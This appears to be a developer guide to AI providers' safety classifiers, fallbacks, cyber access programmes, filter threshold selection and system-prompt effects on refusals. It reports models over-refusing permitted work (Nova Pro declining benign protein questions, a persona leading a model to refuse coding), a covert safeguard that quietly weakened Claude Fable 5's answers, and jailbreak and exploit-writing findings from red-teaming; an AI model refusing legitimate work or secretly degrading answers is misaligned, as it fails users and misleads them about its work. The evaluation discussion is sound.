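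If the developer hasn't set up fallback, Anthropic advises discarding any partial output. The application must then remove or rephrase the message that caused the block, or clear the conversation. Anthropic warns that continuing otherwise will lead to more blocks.

Fallback can also be missing from part of an application. Developers may add it to the main request but leave it out of the code that retries after an error. When an agent's tool makes its own call to a model, that call needs its own setting. Batch requests don't accept `fallbacks`. Claude Haiku 5.5 doesn't support the setting either, so for Haiku the retry has to run in the customer's software.

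### OpenAI: from one request to the whole account

OpenAI classifies requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk level, OpenAI warns it, usually seven days before cutting off its access. The organisation could lose most of that week if the warning goes to an inbox that nobody checks. OpenAI describes this process for GPT-5, but its sample code uses a much newer model, so the process probably covers later models too.

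When a user may be breaking its policies, OpenAI can take the milder step of delaying the streamed response while it runs extra checks. It suggests that developers show a loading symbol during the delay. A longer timeout would also help, because the software may otherwise treat the delay as an outage and resend the same risky question.

Safety identifiers, the hashed user IDs introduced earlier, let OpenAI act against one person instead of the hospital. The application has to send the same value each time and to each API separately, because an identifier sent with text requests doesn't carry over to voice or image requests. Once OpenAI judges with high confidence that a violation has occurred, every later request with that identifier fails with the error `identifier blocked`. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. If a ward's nurses share one login and the hospital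 hashes that login, one person's conduct could lock out all of them. The hospital must also stop a blocked user from opening a new account.

OpenAI has a separate process for cybersecurity. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, it applies extra safeguards to models that it rates High or Critical for hacking ability. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access, and requests then fail with the code `cyber_policy`. With safety identifiers, it can limit the suspension to one user instead of the whole organisation, after warnings and a human review. OpenAI refers to a seven-day period for these suspensions, and customers can appeal to its support team to regain access sooner. It acknowledges that the system will sometimes flag legitimate security research.

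Some customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts and answers. For these customers, OpenAI adds a check on each request, probably because it can't review the traffic later. A single suspicious request can return the code `cyber_policy`, even in the middle of a streamed answer. The same code can also indicate a suspension. If harmless requests from the same user also fail, it is probably a suspension.

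A hospital may want zero retention to protect patients, but OpenAI then screens its individual requests more closely. For Fable and models of similar or greater ability, Anthropic requires all traffic to be retained for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' clouds. It says that it uses the data only for safety and logs each time a person views it. A hospital whose rules forbid any retention would have to choose another model.

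### One model ID, different safeguards

OpenAI relaxes its cybersecurity safeguards for approved customers through a programme called Daybreak. Its lower tier, Blue, is for defensive work such as analysing malware. The higher tier, Red, also covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems to find weaknesses. The same model ID can behave differently for two organisations, as these examples from OpenAI show:

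| Model | No approval, or Daybreak off | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI's phrase "reduced refusals" covers the screening that OpenAI normally runs around the model as well as the model's own behaviour. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* reports that Blue removes this screening, but that the model may still refuse requests with an obvious potential for misuse. An approved customer can therefore still receive a text refusal.

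Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak for a project. The application can then choose the tier for each request with the `access_programs.cyber` setting. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* gives `daybreak_blue` as the value for GPT-6 Sol, even for organisations that also have Red approval, and `standard` as the value that keeps the normal safeguards.

If the setting is left out, GPT-6.1 Terra and later models use standard safeguards, while earlier models use the highest tier available to the project. A Blue customer that moves from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol loses the reduced refusals whatever the setting, because Blue doesn't apply to the newer model. Its security staff might attribute the extra refusals to a more cautious model rather than to the change in their access.

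One model can also have two names. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* lists an alias, `gpt-daybreak-blue-latest`, that points by default to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model that other customers use with standard safeguards. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted for vetted partners.

OpenAI forbids the use of Daybreak in customer-facing products. The hospital's security team could use it in an internal project but not in the patient chatbot. Tests the team ran under Daybreak would be weak evidence of how the chatbot will respond, even if both call the same model.

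### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

All the safeguards described so far leave some sign, if only a delay, but in June 2026 Anthropic released a model, Claude Fable 5, with one designed to leave none. The model still answered certain requests about building frontier language models, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, which describes its testing and safeguards (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Fortune). The blogger Willison (2026) quoted the original text, in which Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

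Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, and that this would widen the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, pointed out that AI work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease could suffer too.

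Anthropic restricted the requests because it feared speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, and its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it said it hid the restriction because users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause fewer false positives.

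That argument has some merit, since anyone who can see that a request was blocked can keep rewording it until it passes. But the secrecy also left paying customers unable to tell a weakened answer from the model's best. A team comparing models on this kind of work would have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a limitation of the model, because no field in the response showed that the safeguard had been applied.

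Anthropic reversed the policy almost immediately. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize," a spokesperson told Goldman the day after the launch, warning that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. According to the changelog of its *System Card* (2026), on 11 June Anthropic replaced its description of the first version with a description of a safeguard that falls back to an Opus model. API customers now see these blocks under the category `frontier_llm`. Willison welcomed the openness but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

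### How broad the safeguards should be

Anthropic bases its case for broad safeguards on what the model can do without them. In one exercise, six teams had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus, with help from Mythos 5. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model can make up for missing expertise, which would also help someone designing a weapon. The evidence is limited, because there were only six teams and the task was protective. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for novel biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

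In another test, Anthropic asked models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, without specific training for the task. The same skill could help to design a treatment or a dangerous virus, and a classifier can't identify the user's intent from the request alone.

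The safeguards seem to stop direct misuse. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive hacking tasks with its classifiers on and didn't try to evade them, the model made no progress. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

To catch disguised attacks, Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says that Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. With a larger margin, a small jailbreak might unblock only the harmless requests within it and leave dangerous ones blocked.

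The same announcement shows how a margin can grow. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Every other model that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags routine coding and debugging more often. The classifier added little protection against this technique, since an attacker could have used another model.

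The Amazon report also led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it could not verify their nationality. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July. Fallback responds only to classifier blocks and would not have protected an application from the suspension, so a hospital that depends on one model needs a separate plan for losing access to it.

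At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. This average is a poor guide for a biology laboratory, because Anthropic then sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. In August it narrowed the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its own testing, with the change most noticeable for everyday health and educational questions. A clinic that had 100 such fallbacks a week might now expect about 15, if its questions resemble those in Anthropic's test.

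Specialists gained less, because Anthropic still expects Fable to block a large fraction of the questions it considers open to misuse in virology, toxicology and drug design. Anthropic doesn't recommend the model for professional biology research, yet it lists biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. These statements can both be true if Anthropic counts a blocked toxicology question as a correct detection of a risky subject no matter who asked, even though a toxicologist with a legitimate reason for asking would consider the block a mistake.

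Security workers face a similar problem, because finding a flaw to fix it can look much like finding one to exploit it. Access programmes help people who can prove their identity, but favour established organisations. According to OpenAI, an individual who applies for Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and cannot apply for Red.

Fallback makes a false positive less harmful, since the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of none. That answer may be good enough for a nurse asking about an overdose. A drug-design team, however, often wouldn't get the abilities it chose Fable for. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 in areas where Fable's classifiers trigger, so the fallback model's results in the team's own field are a better guide to whether Fable is worth buying.

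### Handling each outcome

If a medical answer stops after "the usual maximum dose is" or just before a warning, a nurse may act on half an instruction, so the application should withdraw the text or clearly mark it as incomplete. When legitimate work is repeatedly blocked, OpenAI asks customers to send its support team the exact message, model, time and request ID, with a short description of the task that leaves out sensitive data.

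| Outcome | How to recognise it | What the application should do |
|---|---|---|
| Text refusal | A normal response in ordinary sentences, with no reliable label | Show it to the user. If it is an over-refusal, revise the system prompt or test another model. Filter settings and automatic fallback won't change it. |
| Status 200 with a refusal stop reason | Anthropic's `stop_reason` is "refusal" | Retry on a different model, or show a prepared message and remove the blocked turn from the conversation. For `reasoning_extraction`, change the prompt. |
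| 400 error | A filter's reason code on the Gemini API, `content_filter` on Azure, or a failed input check at Anthropic | Read the code before doing anything else. Correct an invalid request. For a filter block, show a prepared message and don't resend the same text. |
| Mid-stream stop | A "refusal" stop reason after some text at Anthropic, a `content_filter` finish reason on Azure, or a `cyber_policy` error during a stream at OpenAI | Withdraw the partial answer or mark it as incomplete. If Anthropic's fallback has continued the answer, keep the text and record the change of model. |
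| Revoked access | `identifier blocked` at OpenAI, or `cyber_policy` on harmless requests too | Stop retrying. Find out whether one user or the whole organisation has lost access, investigate the activity, and contact support. Move essential work to a backup that the hospital has already approved. |

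## Choosing a filter threshold

The right threshold depends on how often users send harmful requests, how well the filter separates them from harmless ones, and how much worse a miss is than a wrongful block. A provider that sets one default for all its customers can't know these things about a particular application, so the customer has to measure them.

### What each setting costs

Suppose an application receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 200 are harmful. The team can choose among three settings. Precision, in the last column, is the share of blocked requests that were harmful.

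| Setting | Share of harmful requests caught | Share of harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 70% | 0.2% | 140 | 60 | 200 | 41% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 180 | 20 | 998 | 15% |
| Strict | 97% | 4% | 194 | 6 | 3,992 | 5% |

If a strict filter setting catches 97% of harmful requests and blocks 4% of harmless ones, about 95% of the requests it blocks are harmless. This is because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 500 to one, so the filter blocks about 20 harmless requests for every harmful one it receives. In a test set with equal numbers of each, the same setting's precision (the share of blocked requests that are harmful) would be 96%.

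Moving from the loose setting to the middle one stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks about 798 more harmless ones, or about 20 harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one stopped. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops 14 more harmful requests and blocks 2,994 more harmless ones, or about 214 for each.

Whether that is worth it depends on the harm. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compares moderation models with a formula for the average cost per request:

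R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful, FA is the share of harmless requests the filter blocks, and Miss is the share of harmful requests it lets through. The customer supplies λ, the number of wrongful blocks that would be as bad as one miss. With the figures above, having no filter is best if λ is below about 1.4, the loose setting is best between 1.4 and 20, the middle one between 20 and 214, and the strict one above 214.

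Few teams can name an exact value for λ, but they can usually tell which range it falls in. For example, a miss that helps someone make a poison is far worse than annoying 214 users, while a miss that lets through a mild insult is probably not as bad as annoying 20.

The best threshold also depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. If 10% of requests were harmful, as they might be in a queue of posts that users had reported, the same strict setting would have a precision of 73%, and each extra harmful request it caught compared with the middle setting would come with about four wrongful blocks instead of 214. A threshold's success in one application is therefore weak evidence that it will work well in another, even with the same filter.

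### Measuring a filter on the application's own traffic

The team should start with a written policy that defines what the application must stop and what it must allow, with examples of borderline cases. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which describes a filter built for the Singapore government, recommends starting with a set of harm categories that matches the real use. Without a written policy, two people labelling the nurse's question about a lethal dose could disagree because they are applying different rules, and the team would blame the filter for the difference.

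Next, the team collects examples. A random sample of real traffic shows how often the filter blocks harmless requests, but it contains few harmful ones. In the example above, 1,000 random requests would include about two. The team therefore needs a separate set of harmful requests from incident reports, user complaints and its own staff, as well as examples written to defeat the filter.

Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe one way to produce adversarial examples in *Lost in Localization*. One language model wrote test messages, a second studied the filter's mistakes and suggested improvements, and a person discarded results that made no sense. The researchers looked for harmless messages that the filter would flag as well as harmful ones that it would miss. A team that collects only attacks will learn nothing about over-refusal. Teams should also report the catch rate on adversarial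 examples separately, because an average over ordinary and adversarial requests depends mostly on how many of each they included.

People then label the examples without seeing the filter's ratings. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) had two people independently label 571 of their 1,250 conversations. Two more reviewers helped settle the disagreements, and one of the original labellers applied the clarified rules to the rest. This takes much less work than labelling everything twice, and the disagreements show where the policy is unclear.

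Language models can do some of the labelling if the team checks them first. Chua and colleagues compared six models with six trained people on 50 examples, kept the three models that agreed best with the people, and used their majority vote. Fifty examples are enough to reject a poor labeller but too few to show that a good one is reliable on rare kinds of harm.

The number of examples limits how precisely the team can estimate the error rates. If the filter blocks 10 of 1,000 harmless requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%, or about 540 to 1,830 wrongful blocks a day in this example. If it catches 180 of 200 harmful requests, the true catch rate is probably between 85% and 93%. A team choosing between settings that differ by less than these margins of error needs more examples.

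The team then runs the filter in score-only mode, in which it rates text without blocking it. OpenAI's moderation tool always works this way. On Amazon Bedrock, the console option for this is "Detect (no action)", according to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. Microsoft requires approval to use its main harm filters this way. Its separate text-moderation service, Azure AI Content Safety, may be a way round that restriction. Hu and colleagues, some of whom work at Microsoft, took their ratings from that service. The test software also has to recognise when content has not been checked. OpenAI may return an error instead of scores, and it gives images a score of 0 in categories that it can check only in text. Counting either as a low-risk score would make the traffic look safer than it is.

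The team plots the share of harmful requests caught against the share of harmless requests blocked at each possible threshold. OpenAI's scores run from 0 to 1, so they produce a nearly continuous curve. A filter with three blocking levels gives only three points, so even the best setting may be a poor one.

Kivlichan's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the scores from OpenAI's 2024 classifier as a more accurate measure of the probability that content violates OpenAI's policies. Those policies may differ from the customer's, and the probability also depends on the mix of traffic. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one developer asked whether to allow an image that OpenAI had flagged with a score below 50%, and another participant complained that developers have to guess the cut-offs behind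 the flags. A customer with labelled examples can ignore the flag and set its own cut-off for each score.

Each category needs its own threshold, since missing content about suicide methods has very different consequences from missing an insult. But a request fails if any one category blocks it, so the team should also count how many harmless requests the filters block in total. Four filters that each block 0.5% of harmless requests could together block almost 2%.

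Prompts and answers also need separate thresholds. Hu and colleagues tested this with Azure's filter at its medium threshold, on conversations with GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. They counted an answer as useful if it was harmless, relevant and shown to the user. This included refusals that addressed the request.

| What the filter checked | Conversations with a useful answer | Conversations with a harmful answer shown |
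|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.0% | 3.68% |
| Answers only | 85.68% | 2.40% |
| Prompts only | 47.84% | 1.28% |
| Both | 45.84% | 0.96% |

Checking prompts caused so many wrongful blocks because the filter stopped alarming prompts that the models would mostly have handled safely. The test set deliberately contained many harmful prompts, so in ordinary use the filter would block a much smaller share of conversations and users would see harmful answers less often. When Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 real inputs, wrongful blocks and harmful answers changed in the same direction as on the test set, but at far lower rates.

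They suggest setting a ceiling on the rate of harmful answers and then choosing the most useful option below it. That would be checking answers only with a ceiling of 3%, prompts only with a ceiling of 2%, and both with a ceiling of 1%. The ceiling should allow for chance, because the 2.40% figure comes from only 30 conversations and the true rate could be as high as 3.4%.

Finally, the team tests the chosen thresholds on examples it didn't use to choose them, since some thresholds work well only on the original sample. Tan and colleagues split their data by time, which makes sense here because the filter will handle requests made after the team collected its examples. If the results are much worse on the new data, the team should collect more examples and choose again. It will also need to repeat the process when the provider replaces the classifier.

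### Adding a review band

The team could combine two settings by blocking requests that the loose setting flags and sending those that only the middle setting adds to a human reviewer. In the example, the filter would block 340 requests a day, and reviewers would see another 838, including 40 harmful ones. At 30 seconds each, the reviews would take about seven hours a day, compared with about 35 hours for reviewing everything the strict setting flags.

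Having people review the items a filter is least confident about works only if the filter is less confident when it is wrong. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu tested this on general-purpose models acting as moderators by calculating the error rate that would remain if people reviewed the least confident half of each model's decisions. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% on the remaining half. For another open model, OLMo-2-7B, it was still 24.7%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. A team can run the same check on its labelled examples before it hires reviewers.

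Reviewers can also defer to the filter too readily. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) raises this risk about services that flag too much. Mixing in some unflagged requests and hiding the scores from reviewers would show whether they are making their own judgements.

Rewriting flagged answers is another alternative to blocking them. Hu and colleagues had a small language model rewrite each answer that Azure's filter flagged, then checked the result with the same filter. The share of conversations with a useful answer rose from 85.68% to 95.04%, with no increase in harmful answers. But some rewritten answers about subjects close to self-harm left out crisis resources, so a hospital would need to check separately that those resources were included.

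### How errors add up across many steps

An agent may read documents, call tools and write several drafts during a task, and the filter may scan every step. If each check wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless text and the checks are independent, ten checks will stop about 4.9% of harmless runs (1 − 0.995^10), and 50 checks will stop about 22%.

To wrongly stop only 1% of ten-step runs, a filter can wrongly stop only about 0.1% of individual steps. A threshold chosen for single questions may therefore be far too strict for an agent on the same model. Long conversations have the same problem, since each turn is another chance for a wrongful block.

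Real checks are not fully independent. An agent that copies a passage about poisoning from one step to the next will probably trigger the filter at every step or at none, so its total error rate will be lower than calculated. In the Azure test, checking answers reduced usefulness by 8 percentage points when it was the only check, but by only 2 points when the filter was already checking prompts, because many of the same conversations triggered both checks.

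Repeated checks also give the filter more chances to catch real harm, so the team shouldn't remove them all. It could keep a check before any action that is hard to undo, such as sending an email or changing a patient's record, because a check on the final answer comes too late to prevent it. It could loosen or drop the checks on intermediate text. The best measure is the share of complete harmless runs that the filter stops, which the team can count directly.

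### How accurate the commercial filters are

Providers publish little about their filters' error rates. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which lists a score for each category of its moderation classifier.

| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 |
| Violence | 0.875 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 |
| Stated intention to self-harm | 0.826 |
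| Hate | 0.790 |
| Advice on illicit acts | 0.747 |
| Threatening hate | 0.711 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.673 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.637 |

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows precision at every level of recall (the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches). Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. A perfect classifier scores 1. One that guesses at random scores about the share of harmful texts in the test, so a rare category tends to score lower even if the classifier is equally good at it. OpenAI doesn't list those shares, so it is hard to know how much of the gap between 0.637 and 0.950 comes from the classifier.

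The area also averages over all thresholds, so a customer can't use it to predict wrongful blocks at a particular threshold. The document dates from June 2026, but OpenAI ran the tests when it released the model in September 2024, using only text from public datasets. The figures are most useful for showing where to test hardest, which for a hospital would be instructions for self-harm.

In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services on English hate speech and measured their false positives, using datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table shows results for Civil Comments, which contains long and mostly explicit comments, and for the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), where much of the hate is implied. Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company.

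| Service | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hateful text missed | SBIC: harmless text flagged | SBIC: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

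No service did well on both datasets, and the ranking depended on the kind of text. Perspective had the fewest false positives on Civil Comments, which its own developer, Jigsaw, published, but it flagged more than a fifth of the harmless texts in SBIC. All five services relied too heavily on words for groups of people, such as "gay" or "Muslim". They flagged neutral descriptions, reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate, but missed insults that named no group.

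Some of the errors came from the thresholds rather than the classifiers. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written implied hate, Perspective missed 75.4% of hateful texts and flagged only 1.2% of harmless ones. Yet it scored a hateful text higher than a harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught much more hate and produced some extra false positives.

These results don't transfer directly to the filters in this guide. Comprehend is a different Amazon product from Bedrock Guardrails, Google's service is separate from the Gemini filters, and OpenAI released its current classifier after the tests. The study also covers only hate speech. It is more useful as evidence that error rates vary widely between kinds of text than as a guide to choosing a provider today.

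Other tests mostly found too little blocking. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of real failures of language-model applications, reports that the services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perspective had low false-positive rates but detected only 10% to 50% of the unsafe conversations. Specialised guard models caught more in some cases, but with many more false positives. In the Azure test, 30 of the 46 harmful answers passed the filter at its medium threshold. The sample is small, and a safety-trained model had already let these answers through, so they were probably harder than average to detect.

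Language makes a large difference to how well filters work. Chua and colleagues built a test of 1,341 messages in Singlish, an English-based language of Singapore, and translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Both they and Tan's team scored filters with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 100. In Tan and colleagues' results, OpenAI's filter scored 64.0 in Singlish and 7.4 in Tamil, Azure's scored 66.0 and 48.7, and Google's Model Armor, a filtering service separate from the Gemini settings, scored 62.5 and 73.4. Amazon's Bedrock filter scored 69.6 in Singlish, and Tan and colleagues treat Tamil as unsupported. In Chua and colleagues' tests, the Bedrock filter scored below 1 in both Tamil and Chinese. AWS's newer Standard tier covers more languages and may do better.

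F1 is a poor measure of wrongful blocks here because about 77% of the messages were harmful. A filter that flagged everything would score about 87, higher than any of these services. Their low scores mainly reflect harmful messages they missed. OpenAI's result implies that its filter caught roughly half of the harmful Singlish messages and about 4% of the Tamil ones. At that rate, the filter offers Tamil speakers almost no protection, which an average over all languages would hide.

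Most filters also wrongly flagged a Singlish phrase about jumping onto the railway track as a serious sign of self-harm, although local people use it to express frustration. When Tan and colleagues added random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case to the Singlish messages, the score of OpenAI's filter fell from 64.0 to 52.2. Test examples should therefore keep the spelling and slang of real users.

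### Strict and loose settings by use

The case for strict settings is strong for a children's tutor, because a sexual or violent answer could harm a child, while a child whose question is wrongly blocked can usually just rephrase it. But if harmful requests are rare, say 20 in 100,000, moving from the middle setting to the strict one would wrongly block about 2,140 more questions for each additional harmful one it caught. It would make more sense to filter the tutor's answers strictly and the children's questions more leniently.

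The tutor's developers also have to decide whether it teaches sex education and label their examples accordingly, because lowering the threshold won't make that decision for them. Chua and colleagues class a message about how condoms work as unsuitable for minors, while OpenAI's definition of sexual content excludes sex education. A blocked message about self-harm may come from a child asking for help, so the application should show a supportive message and alert a responsible adult where its policy allows.

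A loose threshold suits questions from a hospital's logged-in staff, but the hospital's public website needs a stricter one. When the filter blocks a message there, the site should offer crisis support instead of an error message.

A general filter can miss harm described in medical language, and changing the threshold won't help much if the filter doesn't recognise the danger. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for steps to administer intravenous nutrition as an enema. It reads like a routine clinical question, but the procedure could cause infection or injury. The paper's filter, trained on medical, financial and legal examples, outperformed WildGuard, a leading open filter, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses in a test labelled by experts. This is a reason for a hospital to have clinicians label the examples.

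A content-moderation team that uses a language model to summarise or translate reported posts needs it to process harmful text. A strict input filter would block the posts that most need attention, so the team should use the loosest setting available or record scores without blocking. If the team is instead using the filter to find harmful posts, a strict threshold makes sense, because harm is common in the queue and a person decides what to do with each flagged post. Automatic deletion at the same threshold would remove many of the replies to hate speech that Hartmann and colleagues found the services flagging.

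**Fiction.** A filter that flags a crime novel for violence may be working correctly. OpenAI's violence category, for example, covers any content that depicts death, violence or injury, and in OpenAI's sample output a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. Hartmann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which OpenAI's filter flagged a substantial share of 3,309 machine-written synopses of popular American television shows. A writing tool should loosen or turn off the violence filter where the provider allows it, but keep a strict threshold for sexual content involving minors. It might also stay strict on instructions for illicit acts, since a story can show a character building a bomb without including a working method.

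## Other settings that change safety behaviour

A model's output depends partly on the system prompt, the sampling settings, the amount of reasoning, the available tools and documents, the length of the conversation and any extra training. Customers usually choose these settings for reasons other than safety. A team that changes one of them while comparing two models may mistake its effect for a difference between the models.

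### The system prompt

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) sent the same requests to 13 models under 72 system prompts. Each prompt set one priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Some were vague, others gave conditions, and the most detailed also told the model what to do when in doubt.

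A rise in refusals could mean that a model has become better at recognising unsafe requests, or only that it refuses more of everything. To separate the two, Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated two numbers from H, the share of unsafe requests the model refused, and F, the share of safe requests it refused:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means the model separates unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means it refuses more readily.

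The system prompts mainly changed c, which averaged 0.553 under prompts to answer and 0.302 under prompts to refuse, and was lower under prompts to refuse in all 13 models. At the average d′ of about 2.37, that drop would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. More detailed prompts also lowered c, from 0.506 to 0.363, but left d′ almost unchanged, so a longer safety prompt works much like a stricter filter threshold.

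d′ varied far more between models than between prompts. If a hospital's chatbot confuses nurses' questions with dangerous ones, changing the model will probably help more than rewriting the prompt. The evidence on the most capable models is thin, though, because three of them received only 28 to 30 requests each. A judge model (a language model that grades another model's responses) also labelled the responses, and its labels matched a human rater's on only 69% of the 105 responses checked.

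On borderline subjects the effect can be much larger. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested four system prompts on five models, using 36 protein-design requests with five trials of each. A third of the requests were benign, a third borderline and a third about dangerous agents such as toxins. The figures below count both blocks and text refusals.

| Model | No system prompt | Model cast as a careful researcher | User vouched for as a researcher | Model told to refuse when in doubt |
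|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |

The safety instruction made Nova Pro too cautious. It refused in 156 of 180 trials, and only 120 trials involved borderline or dangerous subjects, so it must have refused at least 36 of the 60 benign ones. The instruction hardly changed the Claude models' behaviour because most of their "refusals" were blocks by Anthropic's classifiers.

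Leaving out the system prompt can also change how often a model refuses. DeepSeek R1 refused 15% of these requests without a system prompt, but none with the short research-assistant prompt that Weidener and colleagues used in their main test.

Giving a model a persona (a character or role) in the system prompt can change behaviour that the prompt never mentions. In a pre-registered test on programming tasks, *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) found that a harmless non-programmer persona led one frontier model to hedge and decline to write code. A hospital chatbot given a receptionist persona might likewise decline clinical questions.

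In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including a vampire and a murderous computer. At the start of a conversation, the models answered more unsafe questions and refused more safe ones than they did without a persona. A shift in willingness to refuse can't explain both kinds of error. Professional roles may have milder effects.

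The same setting can also have opposite effects on different models. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) reports that negative personas made all four models tested more toxic, but raised refusals in some and lowered them in others.

### Safety modes that work through the prompt

Mistral and Cohere have offered settings that add safety instructions to the prompt. Mistral's `safe_prompt` placed a short system prompt before the customer's messages, beginning "Always assist with care, respect, and truth." Mistral's *Safe Prompt* now marks the setting as deprecated and recommends Custom Guardrails, where the customer chooses moderation categories and thresholds. A team that switches should repeat its tests, because a moderation check is replacing an instruction to the model.

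Cohere still offers its safety setting, `safety_mode`, which has two values on current models, according to Cohere's *Safety Modes*. In STRICT mode, the model is instructed to reject any request for violent, hateful, false or sexual content. CONTEXTUAL mode, the default, allows information and creative writing on these subjects but nothing that could lead to harm. When asked to explain in gory detail how people died of the plague, the model declined in STRICT mode and answered in CONTEXTUAL mode. Both modes keep protections against core harms such as child abuse.

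The same mode can use different instructions on different models. On Cohere's older models, the instructions for both modes included referring people who asked for medical advice to a professional. The instructions for Command R7B and Command A leave that out, so a hospital that relied on that instruction would have to add it to its own system prompt when upgrading.

Cohere also applies CONTEXTUAL whenever a request includes tools or documents, whatever value the application sends. If the hospital chose STRICT and later connected a drug database, it would lose the stricter instructions. Cohere warns that the modes are not optimised for its Command A Reasoning model when reasoning is on.

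The documented safety settings can also differ between platforms. Cohere removed the OFF setting from Command R7B and later models, yet Oracle's *Cohere Command A (New)* lists "Off" as an option for Command A on Oracle's cloud. Customers there should test what the option does. Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* offers different safety wording for different models, so an instruction may not work equally well after a model upgrade.

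### Why identical requests get different answers

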